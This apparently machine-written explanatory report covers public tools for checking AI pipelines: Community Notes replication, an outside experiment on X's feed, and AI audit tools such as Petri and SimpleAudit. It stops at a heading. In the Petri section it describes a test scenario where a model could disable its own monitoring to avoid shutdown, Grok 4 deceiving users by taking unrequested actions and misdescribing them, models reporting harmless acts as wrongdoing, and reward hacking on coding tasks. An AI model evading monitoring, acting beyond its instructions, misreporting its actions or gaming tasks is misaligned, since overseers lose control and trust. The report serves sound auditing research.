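# Public tools for simulating, validating and verifying what AI pipelines do: scope and limits

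## What public audit tools are asked to check

An AI pipeline is a model together with the data, prompts, settings, filters and software tools that turn its output into an action. An action is a step with an effect outside the model, such as ranking a post in a feed, stopping a payment or sending a command to another program. The people affected usually see little more than the action. A public audit tool is software or data that anyone may use to check a pipeline without the operator's permission or a confidentiality agreement. It might be published source code that readers can run themselves, a script that sends test inputs to a website, or a program that checks a cryptographic proof.

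Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, usually against standards set beforehand. Auditability is a system's capacity to undergo one. They distinguish it from explainability, because a system built on a large model can leave logs and documents that an outsider can check even if nobody understands why the model gave a particular answer. They also note that organisations rarely share the results of their internal audits, and that outsiders tend not to trust those audits. Public tools are one response to both problems.

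### Why the action depends on more than the model

"Pipeline" also commonly means the process that turns raw data into a working model, as in *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026). Auditing actions requires the run-time meaning, which is what happens between a request arriving and something changing in the world.

In an invented example, a benefits agency pays a monthly allowance to 100,000 people and wants to find those who no longer qualify. Its pipeline retrieves each claimant's file *x* from a database. A model reads the file and returns a score *s(x)* between 0 and 1, which is higher for files that resemble past cases of lost eligibility. The score ranks files and is not a probability. A rule then compares the score with a threshold *t*, and if *s(x)* ≥ *t*, the pipeline calls a software tool that suspends the payment.

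One claimant's file scores 0.72. With the threshold at 0.80 her payment continues, and with the threshold at 0.70 it stops. The model, the file and the score are the same in both cases. Across all claimants the effect might look like this:

| Threshold | Payments suspended | Claimants no longer eligible | Claimants still eligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1,000 | 700 | 300 |
| 0.70 | 4,000 | 1,400 | 2,600 |

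The lower threshold catches twice as many ineligible claimants, which an agency might cite in its defence, but it also raises the share of suspensions that affect people with valid claims from 30% to 65%. Testing the model alone would not reveal this difference between the thresholds.

Something similar happened in Britain, without AI. According to *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, the tax authority HMRC matched airline passenger data against its list of Child Benefit claimants to find people who had left the country. In a 2024 pilot, staff first checked payroll records for signs of continuing UK employment and dropped 12% of the matches before contacting anyone. For the first rollout, in August 2025, HMRC moved the payroll check to the end of the process. The matching also covered five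 years instead of 12 months, a change HMRC had not planned and noticed only after the rollout had begun. HMRC suspended payments to 23,794 claimants and later confirmed that 59% of them were eligible. The comparable figure for the pilot was 46%, though part of the rise may come from HMRC's later decision to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone. HMRC told the auditors that staff, not an automated system, made the decisions to suspend payments. Still, the process had the same parts as the invented agency's (a data match, a filter and an action), and the harm came from changes to the filter and the data.

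The parts surrounding a language model include text, such as the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the operator places before the user's words. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages on X. According to xAI's explanation, quoted at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), a software update had brought back old instructions, including one to match the tone of the post Grok was answering. The update was live for 16 hours. xAI blamed the prompt and not the underlying language model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*.

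Smaller changes can be harder to spot. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traced complaints about the company's coding assistant to three changes: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions, and a system-prompt line that capped the length of answers. Programmers who used the same models through Anthropic's programming interface saw no change. An auditor testing through that interface in early April would therefore have found nothing wrong, while users of the assistant were getting worse results. Both this account and xAI's come from the companies themselves, and outsiders have had to take them largely on trust.

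Better public evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model must work out by playing. The model plays through a harness, the software that shows it the game, carries out its moves and controls what it can remember. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the benchmark's organiser, ARC Prize, gives the model's scores in two harnesses. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in a plain harness that carried forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 98.6% in one that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. At low effort, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. Reasoning effort made a large difference only in the plain harness, so an auditor cannot always study settings one at a time and add up their effects. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026)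 had described a similar jump from changing harness settings for an earlier model.

Real pipelines also have more parts than the invented agency's. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual protective layers around a deployed language model: a filter for known patterns that takes little compute, then a second model that classifies content as safe or unsafe, then checks on business rules and output format, and sometimes a layer that monitors how a conversation develops. It recommends that operators treat the configuration of these layers as code, with versions, reviews and a change log. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds that a deployed system rarely contains only one model.

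The EU AI Act makes a similar distinction between models and systems. One of its recitals says that models are essential components of AI systems but "do not constitute AI systems on their own". This distinction determines who is responsible for a failure because, as *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) points out, regulators want to give model providers and system providers different duties. Evaluation of full systems has lagged behind. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a count in which 57.3% of responsible-AI measures targeted the model and 3% targeted the full system.

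### Simulation, verification and validation

Engineers distinguish *verification*, which checks a system against its specification, from *validation*, which checks it against its purpose. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes definitions of both from the ISO 9000 family of quality standards. It defines verification as confirmation, through objective evidence, "that specified requirements have been fulfilled", and validation as confirmation that the requirements for "a specific intended use or application" have been fulfilled. Usage varies, and the same glossary also includes a definition of validation close to this sense of verification, but the distinction is still useful.

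Suppose the benefits agency's written policy sets the threshold at 0.70, and an auditor finds that all 4,000 suspensions had scores of at least 0.70. The pipeline passes verification. The auditor has not checked whether it is acceptable to stop 2,600 valid payments in order to catch 1,400 invalid ones, which is a question for validation. HMRC's longer matching period is a real example. It was consistent with the data-sharing agreement, so a check against that agreement would not have flagged it.

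Simulation means running a pipeline, or a copy of it, on invented or recorded inputs so that its actions have no real effect. The agency could disconnect the suspension tool, feed in last year's files and count the payments the pipeline would have stopped. Simulation can provide evidence for either kind of check. In a draft specification on testing AI, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC list it alongside formal methods (mathematical proofs about a program) and evaluation. They also include the interaction between AI components and ordinary software.

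A simulation's result holds for the configuration that ran. HMRC's pilot shows why this matters, although it suspended 3,656 real payments and so was not a simulation. The pilot gave good evidence about a process with an early payroll check and a 12-month window, but HMRC then rolled out a process without either.

### What an auditor can see

How much an auditor can check depends on access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines the terms that most of the later discussion relies on. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's internal workings, including its weights (the numbers set by training), or train it further. Grey-box access falls between the two and gives the auditor a view of some of the internals, to varying degrees. Outside-the-box access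 covers the source code, documentation, training data, deployment details and other material around the model.

In the benefits examples, an auditor with the model's weights can compute that the claimant's file scores 0.72 but still not know whether her payment will stop, because the threshold is not part of the model. An auditor with black-box access to the whole pipeline can submit the file and see that the payment is suspended, but can't tell from the output whether the file scored 0.72 against a threshold of 0.70 or 0.82 against a threshold of 0.80. Casper and colleagues note more generally that black-box access prevents an auditor from studying components separately. Outside-the-box access would reveal the threshold if it included the settings in force.

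In *Auditing AI*, Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues compare black-box access to crash-testing a car and think it is often enough, since it shows how a system behaves from end to end. They are more doubtful about relying only on surrounding material such as training data, because the same data can yield a hiring system that discriminates and one that doesn't. The crash-test comparison assumes that the auditor can test the system with inputs of their choice. A benefits claimant can't send invented files to the agency, so she sees only the input and output in her own case.

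The level of access to a model is also separate from who gets that access. A developer who publishes a model's weights gives everyone white-box access, while an agency may give a contracted auditor black-box access and the public none.

### Four claims

Suppose the agency has published its program, with a threshold of 0.80 in the settings file, and publishes a monthly log of suspensions. The claimant with the score of 0.72 learns by letter that her payment has stopped. She, or a charity or newspaper acting for her, may want to check four claims.

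The first thing to check is that the published program is the one that runs. If someone has lowered the threshold to 0.70 on the agency's server, the published code differs from the running code by one number, and anyone who runs the published version at home on her file will get "continue".

A second claim is that her result came from running that program on her file. Even if the agency runs exactly what it published, it might have retrieved the file of someone with the same name, or a staff member might have stopped the payment by hand.

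The third claim is that the record of actions is complete and unaltered. Showing that it is complete takes different evidence from showing that it is unaltered. A hash chain is a log in which each entry carries a fingerprint of the one before, so anyone who later changes an entry breaks the links after it. Suppose the agency stopped 4,000 payments and its log shows 3,800. If someone deleted the other 200 entries, a hash chain can expose the deletion, provided outsiders kept an earlier fingerprint. If those 200 suspensions were never logged, the chain is intact, and only a count from elsewhere, such as the bank's list of payments, would reveal the gap.

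The fourth claim is that the system behaves acceptably in the cases that occur. To check this, the auditor needs to know the outcomes for real claimants, and someone has to decide what error rate is tolerable. HMRC's figure of 59% came from months of enquiries into individual cases, and inspecting its matching rules could not have replaced those enquiries.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
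| 1. The published program is the one that runs | A fingerprint of the published code, model and settings that matches an attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which software it is running |
| 2. This output came from that program and this input | The stored input, program version and output, with either a rerun that gives the same result or a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the computation was correct without revealing secret inputs |
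| 3. The record of actions is complete and unaltered | A tamper-evident log, and an independent count of actions to compare it with |
| 4. The system behaves acceptably in the cases that occur | Outcomes for a representative set of real cases, with the right answer known for each, and an agreed standard |

Verification means checking the program, the output and the record, while validation means checking behaviour. A pipeline can pass one and fail the other. An agency could publish a threshold of 0.70, prove every computation and keep a perfect log, and 2,600 eligible people would still lose their payments. A pipeline can also behave well all year without anyone outside being able to tell which program was running.

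There are five main positions on how to check these claims. The first is that operators should publish code and data so that anyone can rerun the system and compare results. The second is that auditors should test the system from outside, with inputs they choose and no help from the operator. The third, from cryptographers and hardware designers, is to prove which model or program produced an output while keeping the model secret. The fourth is to keep tamper-evident records of each action that outsiders can check afterwards. The fifth, from critics of these approaches, is that a rigorous audit needs access the public does not have, whatever tools it uses.

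## Publishing code and data so that anyone can rerun the system

Replication means recomputing a system's published decisions from its published code and data. The best-developed case is Community Notes, the volunteer fact-checking programme on the social network X. X publishes the code that decides which notes appear and the ratings that the code uses.

Twitter, now X, launched Community Notes as Birdwatch in 2021. Contributors, who are ordinary users admitted by X, write short notes adding context to posts they consider misleading. Other contributors rate each note Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful. The program uses those ratings to give the note a status of Helpful, Not Helpful or Needs More Ratings, and X shows only notes with Helpful status to the public. About 1.4 million people had written or rated at least one note by June 2026, according to the updated version of *Threats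 to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025). The model in this pipeline is tiny compared with a language model, but it has the usual data, threshold and filters, and the pipeline ends in an action visible to anyone who opens the post.

X says on its help pages that it made the algorithm and data public "so anyone can audit" them. Its instructions on the code-hosting site GitHub are short: install some Python packages, download the data files, which X updates daily, and run one script. If a politician's supporters accuse X of hiding a note by hand, both they and the politician's opponents can run the script to see whether the ratings put the note above the threshold. The strongest argument for open replication is that neither side has to trust X or the other side's auditor, and this holds even if nobody understands or likes the algorithm.

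### How the program scores a note

Before a note could appear, Birdwatch required that it "be found helpful by people who have tended to disagree in their past ratings", as Twitter put it. Researchers call this a bridging algorithm. If the program simply counted votes, the larger political camp could decide which notes appeared.

The program first turns ratings into numbers: 1 for Helpful, 0.5 for Somewhat Helpful and 0 for Not Helpful. It then tries to predict each rating with a formula:

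predicted rating = μ + *i*(rater) + *i*(note) + *f*(rater) × *f*(note)

Here μ is a global average, which reflects how readily contributors as a whole rate notes helpful. The rater's term, *i*(rater), is higher for people who approve of most notes. The two factors, *f*, represent viewpoint. The program estimates one for each rater and each note from the pattern of ratings, without being told who is on the left or the right. Their product is positive when a rater and a note lean the same way. The note's own term, *i*(note), is the helpfulness that remains after accounting for generosity and viewpoint.

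The program chooses all these values together to minimize the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large values. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) gives the penalty weights as 0.15 on the squares of μ and the two *i* terms, and 0.03 on the squares of the factors. Because a note term is penalized five times as heavily as a factor of the same size, the program uses viewpoint to explain as much of the rating pattern as it can, and a note gets a high term only when people of different viewpoints like it.

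Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues report a threshold of 0.4 for the note's term. The publication rule in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) also requires the note's factor to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, which excludes strongly one-sided notes.

In a small invented example, μ is 0.2 and the raters are neither generous nor harsh, so their own terms are 0. They belong to two camps, with factors of +1 and −1. Two notes each receive ten ratings, eight Helpful and two Not Helpful.

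| | Helpful ratings from camp +1 | Helpful ratings from camp −1 | Note's term | Note's factor | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First note | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Not shown |
| Second note | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.6 | 0 | Shown |

For the first note, the formula has to give 1 for one camp and 0 for the other. So 0.2 + *i* + *f* = 1 and 0.2 + *i* − *f* = 0, which gives *i* = 0.3 and *f* = 0.5. For the second note, the average rating is 0.8 in both camps, so viewpoint makes no difference, *f* is 0 and *i* is 0.6. A vote count would have treated the two notes alike. These calculations leave out the penalties. If the program applies them once per rating, *i* falls to about 0.25 for the first note and 0.52 for the second, and the outcomes stay the same.

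The live system has more parts than the scoring formula. *Community Notes* (Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo, 2025) lists five versions of the scoring model, including separate ones for countries where the programme is new, non-English-speaking communities and certain topics. X also locks most notes' statuses after two weeks. Documentation that X updated in March 2025 describes a further model that predicts whether a note will soon lose its Helpful status. This model can hold a note back for up to 180 minutes while more ratings arrive, and every note waits at least 30. The final status still comes from the scoring formula. Anyone who wants to reproduce X's decisions therefore has to run the whole published program, because the formula alone will give some notes the wrong status.

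### Do the recomputed statuses match?

In *Request a Note*, Chuai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied whether notes that users had requested were better than others. They downloaded the public data of May 20, 2025, with 1,787,609 notes and about 150 million ratings, and reran the scoring program. Their results matched 99.7% of the statuses X had assigned.

That is a very good result, though the figure makes the replication look a little better than it is. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found that about 87% of notes have the status Needs More Ratings, so a program that gave every note that status would match 87% of the time. If the comparison covered all the notes, the remaining 0.3% is about 5,400 notes. In the worst case, X was showing all of these to the public, and the replication was wrong about roughly 3% of the notes shown. One of the program's input files also records each note's past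 statuses. A run that keeps the locked ones will agree with X about older notes without really testing anything, so the match is most informative for notes whose status could still change.

Even so, a substantially different scoring program would be unlikely to produce these statuses. This is relevant to two of the claims in the benefits example: that the published program is the one in use, and that a particular output came from it. X develops the code in a separate internal repository and exports it to GitHub whenever it deploys an update, so the public copy is not the running program itself. But the matching outputs are good evidence that the two do the same thing, at least in the cases that came up.

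Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues ran X's code unmodified on data up to June 1, 2026, when the programme had collected 2,750,917 notes, and compared the recomputed scores with the recorded statuses. No note scoring below 0.4 had the status Helpful. Some notes above 0.4 were still waiting for more ratings, which the researchers attributed to scores changing as ratings arrive. They then used the threshold as a natural experiment to test whether having a note published encourages people to write again. They compared first-time authors whose notes scored just above 0.4 with those whose notes scored just below it, on the assumption that chance decides which side a note falls on. The effect was unclear. Outsiders could attempt this comparison only because they could compute the scores of notes that narrowly missed the threshold.

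Anyone can rerun the program without asking permission, but it takes a good deal of computing power. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues recommend high-performance computing. They found that reconstructing each note's score at every moment since launch would take several orders of magnitude more computing power than they had, so they calculated only final scores. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) reports running only the first phase of the program, which brought the time on the full dataset to under 24 hours. It also gives the exact version of the code used, which another team would need to be sure of repeating the calculation.

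In a dataset running to July 2024, Chuai and colleagues found that 13,202 of the 43,782 notes X had shown at some point (30.2%) later lost their Helpful status and disappeared. A user who wants to know whether a note was visible on a particular afternoon needs X's record of past statuses, because rerunning the program on today's ratings won't show that.

### Changing the ratings to see what happens

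Once outsiders can reproduce X's real decisions, they can check whether X followed its own rules. They can also change the inputs and see which decisions would have been different.

In *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) reran the published Community Notes program to measure how much its results depend on the most active raters. Their data ran to December 2, 2025 and contained about 184 million ratings from 1.3 million people, a fifth of whom had supplied about four fifths of the ratings. They deleted every rating from the 10 most active raters and ran the program again, then did the same for larger groups of up to 10,000. They also removed the lock on old notes, which would otherwise have kept those notes at their recorded status regardless of the ratings.

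Removing only 10 people caused 4,587 of the 152,565 notes with Helpful status (3%) to lose it, and another 7,768 notes to lose their Not Helpful status. Removing 10,000 people reduced the overlap between the old and new sets of Not Helpful notes to 69%, measured as the number of notes in both sets divided by the number in either. The paper describes those 10,000 people as about 0.007% of raters, but 10,000 out of 1.3 million is nearly 0.8%.

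It is less clear what the result means. The busiest raters supply so many ratings that deleting them would probably unsettle some notes, whoever had submitted the ratings. Nudo and colleagues compare each run with the full data. A run that deleted the same number of ratings at random would help to separate the influence of these raters from the effect of having less data. Who the raters are could well matter, because in the part of the data where the researchers could label the post's author as a Democrat or a Republican, the most active tenth of raters were more polarised than the rest and leaned Republican. The researchers also note that their method holds everyone else's behaviour fixed, whereas other users, or X itself, might respond if the busiest raters left.

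Chuai and colleagues also used the public code and data to study why notes disappear. X's program describes each rater's viewpoint with a single number. The researchers fitted a version with 200 numbers per rater to identify raters whose past ratings resembled those of a note's author and raters who tended to disagree with that author. Once a note went on display, ratings rose sharply. Like-minded raters became more supportive and opponents more negative, and counterfactual analyses suggest that the opponents' ratings contributed substantially to the disappearances.

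Some unusual features of Community Notes make these experiments possible. Almost everything that determines a note's status is a rating, and the ratings file links each rating to a rater, so researchers can remove a person from the history by deleting rows. X also publishes the real statuses, so researchers can check that their copy works before they alter anything. Each note has the same status for everybody. X has published its feed-ranking code too, but that is a harder case because the feed differs from user to user. In the benefits example, a similar experiment would require the agency to publish every claimant's file, which it could not ethically do.

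Nobody knows how helpful each note in real data truly is, so *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* uses simulated data. It generates notes of known helpfulness and ratings for them, then counts the program's mistakes. One of its measures is the pollution rate, the share of published notes that are in fact unhelpful. Nudo and colleagues summarise the result as showing that even a small minority of bad actors can suppress reliable information. How far this holds outside the simulation depends on how closely the simulated raters resemble real ones.

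### What a rerun cannot settle

A replication starts from the data the operator releases, so it can't show that those data are complete. If X deleted 1,000 ratings before scoring and left them out of the public files, every rerun would still match. Contributors can search the files for the text of their own notes, which gives some protection against crude omissions, but outsiders have no independent count of the ratings to compare with.

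They also can't tell who is behind the ratings. X requires contributors to have a verified phone number and an account at least six months old, but the released data don't show whether one person controls several accounts or whether several contributors are following the same instructions. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes a note that contradicted a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and reached Helpful status after about three hours. The account that had made the claim then asked its roughly 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as not helpful. About a day later, the note lost its status. Journalists found at least twenty more such appeals by this channel and one other.

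Rerunning the program on those ratings would reproduce the loss of status and confirm that X had applied its rules correctly. It would not show that the campaign caused the loss, since nearly a third of displayed notes disappear at some point anyway. According to Princeton CITP's *Fact-checking or Community Notes?* (2025), Elon Musk, who owns X, wrote in February 2025 that governments and traditional media were increasingly gaming the notes. The public data can reveal suspicious patterns, such as bursts of similar ratings, but settling an accusation like Musk's would require information about the people behind the accounts.

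A note with the correct status can still be false, because the program measures agreement among people who usually disagree, and they can all be wrong. Someone has to read the notes to check their accuracy. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite a study in which medical professionals judged 97% of 205 notes about COVID-19 to be accurate, which is encouraging, at least for that subject. Omissions look worse, since Stewart and colleagues cite a report on election misinformation in which 74% of accurate notes never gained enough agreement to appear. The published program can be used to find exactly why each of those notes stayed hidden, but whether a fact-checking system should hide that many accurate notes is a question of validation that people have to answer.

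X's public files identify each post by number but leave out its text and author, so checking what the notes are about requires other data. For their study of requests, Chuai and colleagues had to fetch posts separately through X's paid API, and obtained 133,351 of the 154,090 they were looking for. Researchers can therefore replicate the scoring nearly exactly, but an audit of which posts go uncorrected has gaps.

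There is also some uncertainty about the program itself. Nudo and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully reproduce the timing of X's live processing, its internal locking, or any undocumented rules. They expect these gaps to affect the timing of particular notes more than the overall pattern, which seems reasonable given the 99.7% match. But those details may matter to someone whose complaint concerns one note on one day.

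### AI writers, and Meta's version

Some of the notes now come from AI systems. Once a developer enrols an account as an AI Note Writer, X lets the developer's software search for eligible posts and propose notes on them. Contributors rate these notes, and *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* could score them with the same published program it used for human-written notes. The paper also had to account for collaborative notes, a newer type that goes through several versions on the same post, so a note is no longer always a single fixed text with its own ratings.

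Outsiders can rerun the scoring step whether a person or an AI wrote the note. But the scoring software takes the text as given, so rerunning it can't show which language model wrote a note, what instructions the model had, or why it chose one post over another. If AI systems come to write a large share of the notes, more of the decisions that shape the programme will happen before the scoring step.

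Meta announced in January 2025 that it would replace its partnership with professional fact-checkers in the United States with community notes. Stewart and colleagues describe its programme as modelled on X's, with its own bridging algorithm. It is unclear whether Meta releases the individual ratings needed to rerun its decisions. Stewart and colleagues concentrate on X because X has published its algorithms and data, and the reruns described above all use X's data too. Without Meta's ratings and the statuses it assigned, an outsider could learn from X's code how such a programme works but could not check why a particular note did or did not appear on Facebook.

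## Testing a system from outside

Most operators publish far less than X does about Community Notes, so nobody outside can rerun their decisions. Outsiders can still learn a good deal by using a system themselves or by asking its users what they received.

Testing a system from outside is useful because it examines behaviour, which is what affects people. A claimant loses the same money whichever line of code stopped the payment. Testing the live pipeline also covers changes that a reader of published code could miss, such as a lowered threshold or Grok's revived instructions. Because the auditor doesn't ask permission, the operator can't choose the test cases or withhold the results.

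Probing a live service means sending inputs the auditor chooses to the system that real users get, with its current settings. This suits a website or chatbot that is open to anyone. An auditor who can't invent the inputs, as with the benefits agency, may be able to observe instead, by asking real claimants to share the letters they received. Some actions, such as an AI agent deleting a company's files, are too dangerous or too rare to wait for. The auditor can test for these by running the model in a simulated environment, where the files don't exist and another program makes up the results. Simulation gives the auditor the most freedom in choosing the test, but it differs most from what real users get.

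### Scripted accounts, donated data and experiments on users

A scripted account is one that a program operates. Suppose a newspaper suspects that a video app shows more gambling adverts to younger adults. Its script opens 200 accounts, gives half an age of 19 and half an age of 49, and has all of them watch the same videos. If the younger accounts get clearly more gambling adverts, the stated age is the likely cause, because the script kept everything else the same. The weakness is that these accounts lack the friends and years of history that real people have on the app. The app's terms may also forbid scripted accounts, and its owner may detect and block them.

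Donated data come from real users, who give the auditor a copy of what the service showed them. For example, a charity could collect letters from benefits claimants. But if 200 of 300 donors had lost their payments, the charity couldn't conclude that the agency suspends two thirds of claimants, because people whose payments stopped have more reason to donate. Causes are also hard to identify from donated data alone, because donors differ in so many ways.

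Randomized experiments are better for identifying causes. Researchers randomly assign users to different versions of a service, then compare the groups. A platform can do this with its own users at any time, but outside researchers need a setting that users can change themselves.

### An experiment on X's feed

In 2023, X let users choose between two feeds. The "Following" tab showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first, and the "For you" tab showed posts that X's algorithm had selected and ranked, including some from other accounts. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) used the two tabs to test whether the algorithm changes people's political views. Without X's cooperation, the researchers recruited active American users through the survey company YouGov, randomly assigned each one to a tab, and paid them to stay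 on it for about seven weeks.

YouGov contacted 13,265 people, of whom 6,043 completed the first survey and 4,965 the second. About three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand. The experiment therefore measured what happens when people on the chronological feed switch the algorithm on and when people on the algorithmic feed switch it off.

Switching on the algorithm moved opinions to the right. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithm were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that matter to Republicans, such as immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. These estimates are rough because they rest on only 1,206 people. The 95% confidence interval for the first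 runs from 0.7 to 8.7 points. But an index combining all the questions on policy and current events also shifted, by 0.12 standard deviations, so the result doesn't depend on selecting a question that happened to show an effect. Party identification and hostility towards the other party did not change.

Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on these attitudes, even though this half of the experiment had 3,759 people. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because of whom people follow. Users who switched the algorithm on began following more conservative activists, and people still see posts from the accounts they follow after switching to the chronological feed. This might also explain why an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram, which academics ran with Meta's cooperation, found no political effects, because it only tested switching the algorithm off.

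The journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026), goes a little further, saying the effects persist after users return to a chronological feed. The researchers inferred this by comparing different groups, not by following the same people as they switched away from the chronological feed and back. They acknowledge that people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from the rest in ways the surveys didn't capture.

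The study also used data donated by participants, who could install a browser extension to save the first 100 posts they would see under each tab and then upload them. 784 people did this at the start and 599 at the end. Because each donor supplied both feeds, the researchers could compare what X's algorithm showed a person with what the same person would have seen without it. Posts from news organisations fell from 26.7% of the chronological feed to 11.3% of the algorithmic one. Conservative posts rose from 14.6% to 17.1% and liberal posts from 32.0% to 33.0%. The algorithm favoured conservative content relative to the chronological feed, but liberal posts still outnumbered conservative ones by nearly two to one.

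Working without X limited what the researchers could verify. They could observe which tab a participant used only if that participant ran the extension, and 89% of those who ran it were on the assigned tab. For everyone else, they relied on self-reports. X could also have changed its algorithm halfway through the summer without anyone outside knowing. Even so, the study measured a deployed system in its production configuration with real users, and X had no say in the study.

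### Using one model to test another

Most feed users can look at what they receive, but an AI agent that can send money or edit files needs a different kind of test, because the auditor wants to find failures before a user does. Several free tools now run such tests by using language models to fill every role.

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is one of the best-known tools for testing an AI system from outside. A Petri audit begins with a seed instruction, a short scenario in plain English. In one sample, a hospital administrator asks an AI system to review a difficult patient case. The files include a memo revealing that managers monitor the system's recommendations and will shut down any system that favours expensive treatments. They also include a settings file that can disable the monitoring, and the audit tests whether the AI system uses it.

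A model called the auditor turns this into a conversation. It writes the administrator's messages, and when the target (the model under test) calls a tool, for example to open the patient's file, the auditor makes up the result. It can also rewind the conversation and try another approach if the first one doesn't work. A third model, the judge, then reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on measures such as deceiving the user. The first release had 36 measures.

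Petri runs on Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Inspect handles tasks common to many tests, such as connecting to different companies' models and running code in a sealed-off environment. It changes often. For example, in some set-ups, an agent hitting a resource limit used to end the whole test case, but after a fix listed in the UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* (2026), it ends only that agent. Anyone repeating an audit should therefore record the versions of both the framework and the model.

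SimpleAudit, from mostly Norwegian researchers, has the same three roles but a narrower purpose. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall et al., 2026) describes a public agency that has to choose between several language models and has no safety test in Norwegian. SimpleAudit tests every candidate with the same scenarios, auditor, judge and scoring rules. The judge grades each conversation from 0 (the most severe failure) to 4, and the program converts the average to a score out of 100. Everything can run on the agency's own computers, so the agency doesn't have to send confidential material elsewhere.

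### What the tools have found

Petri is good at finding behaviour that nobody had thought to look for. When Anthropic used it to test whether models would report wrongdoing by a company they worked for, some tried to report harmless acts, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. Someone reading such a transcript learns something definite about the model, regardless of the judge's score.

The averages are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the library to 181 scenarios and ran them with two auditors and three judges. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 scored best among the models of the time, and Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users, often by taking an action nobody had requested and then misdescribing it. But Anthropic warns that the scores mean little in absolute terms, because they depend on how many scenarios invite a given behaviour. Anthropic also had an interest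 in the ranking, since it made both the tool and one of the two top-scoring models. With the third version, it handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people would see the tool's results as neutral. The announcement of that version describes new features but reports no test results.

Gautam and colleagues did more than most to check whether their tool measures anything. They compared models of three sizes, each with a copy altered so that it no longer refused harmful requests. A randomly chosen run of the safe version scored higher than a randomly chosen run of the altered version between 89% and 100% of the time, depending on the size of the model and on which of the more capable auditors and judges they used. They also ran Petri on the same scenarios, and its "concerning" score separated the two versions more than 99% of the time. These results are reassuring, but a model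 with its refusals removed is about the easiest kind for a safety test to detect.

The target had the largest effect on scores, with a partial η² of 0.52, compared with 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. Partial η² is the share of variation that a factor explains after setting aside the variation explained by the other factors. The auditor's share is large enough that the choice of auditor matters a lot. A weak auditor doesn't press hard enough to expose problems, while a very strong one can make even the safe models fail, which removes the differences that the agency wants to see.

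The same model can also score differently from run to run. For safe models, a single run typically differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points. The average of nine runs differed from it by only 0.9 points, and Gautam and colleagues conclude that ten runs are stable to within about one point. This looks too optimistic, because the nine runs were among the same ten, so the two averages would be close anyway. If the runs are independent, a gap of 8.3 points for one run implies that a ten-run average is typically nearly 3 points from its long-run value.

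Testing from outside is still good enough for many comparisons. In a trial with 36 Norwegian scenarios, a Norwegian model called Borealis scored higher than Google's Gemma 3 at all four sizes tested, by 6 points at the largest. At that size it also had fewer severe failures, 15.3% against 22.8%. But on the scenarios about language, Borealis had more severe failures than Gemma at three of the four sizes, which would matter to an agency choosing a model for Norwegian speakers. The largest Borealis also scored only 43.7 out of 100, so it might not be safe enough even though it did better than Gemma overall.

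Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, found that Petri's scores for reward hacking changed with the material they gave the auditor. Reward hacking here means cheating on coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly. When they gave the auditor real software to use as inspiration, average scores fell from 4.8 to 1.3 for one pairing of auditor and target and from 3.9 to 1.8 for another. The other two pairings had hardly shown the behaviour to begin with. When they instead gave the auditor records of the target's past behaviour on a related test, scores rose for all four pairings, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of that rise remained when the auditor got only the abstract of the paper describing the test.

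The targets were the same throughout, so these differences come from the auditor. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) found no significant change in reward hacking when the auditor had real software and system prompts. Slater and colleagues tried those materials too, and scores fell for three of their four pairings. Until someone explains why the two studies disagree, a Petri score for reward hacking should come with a full description of what the auditor was given.

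### How often the judge is wrong

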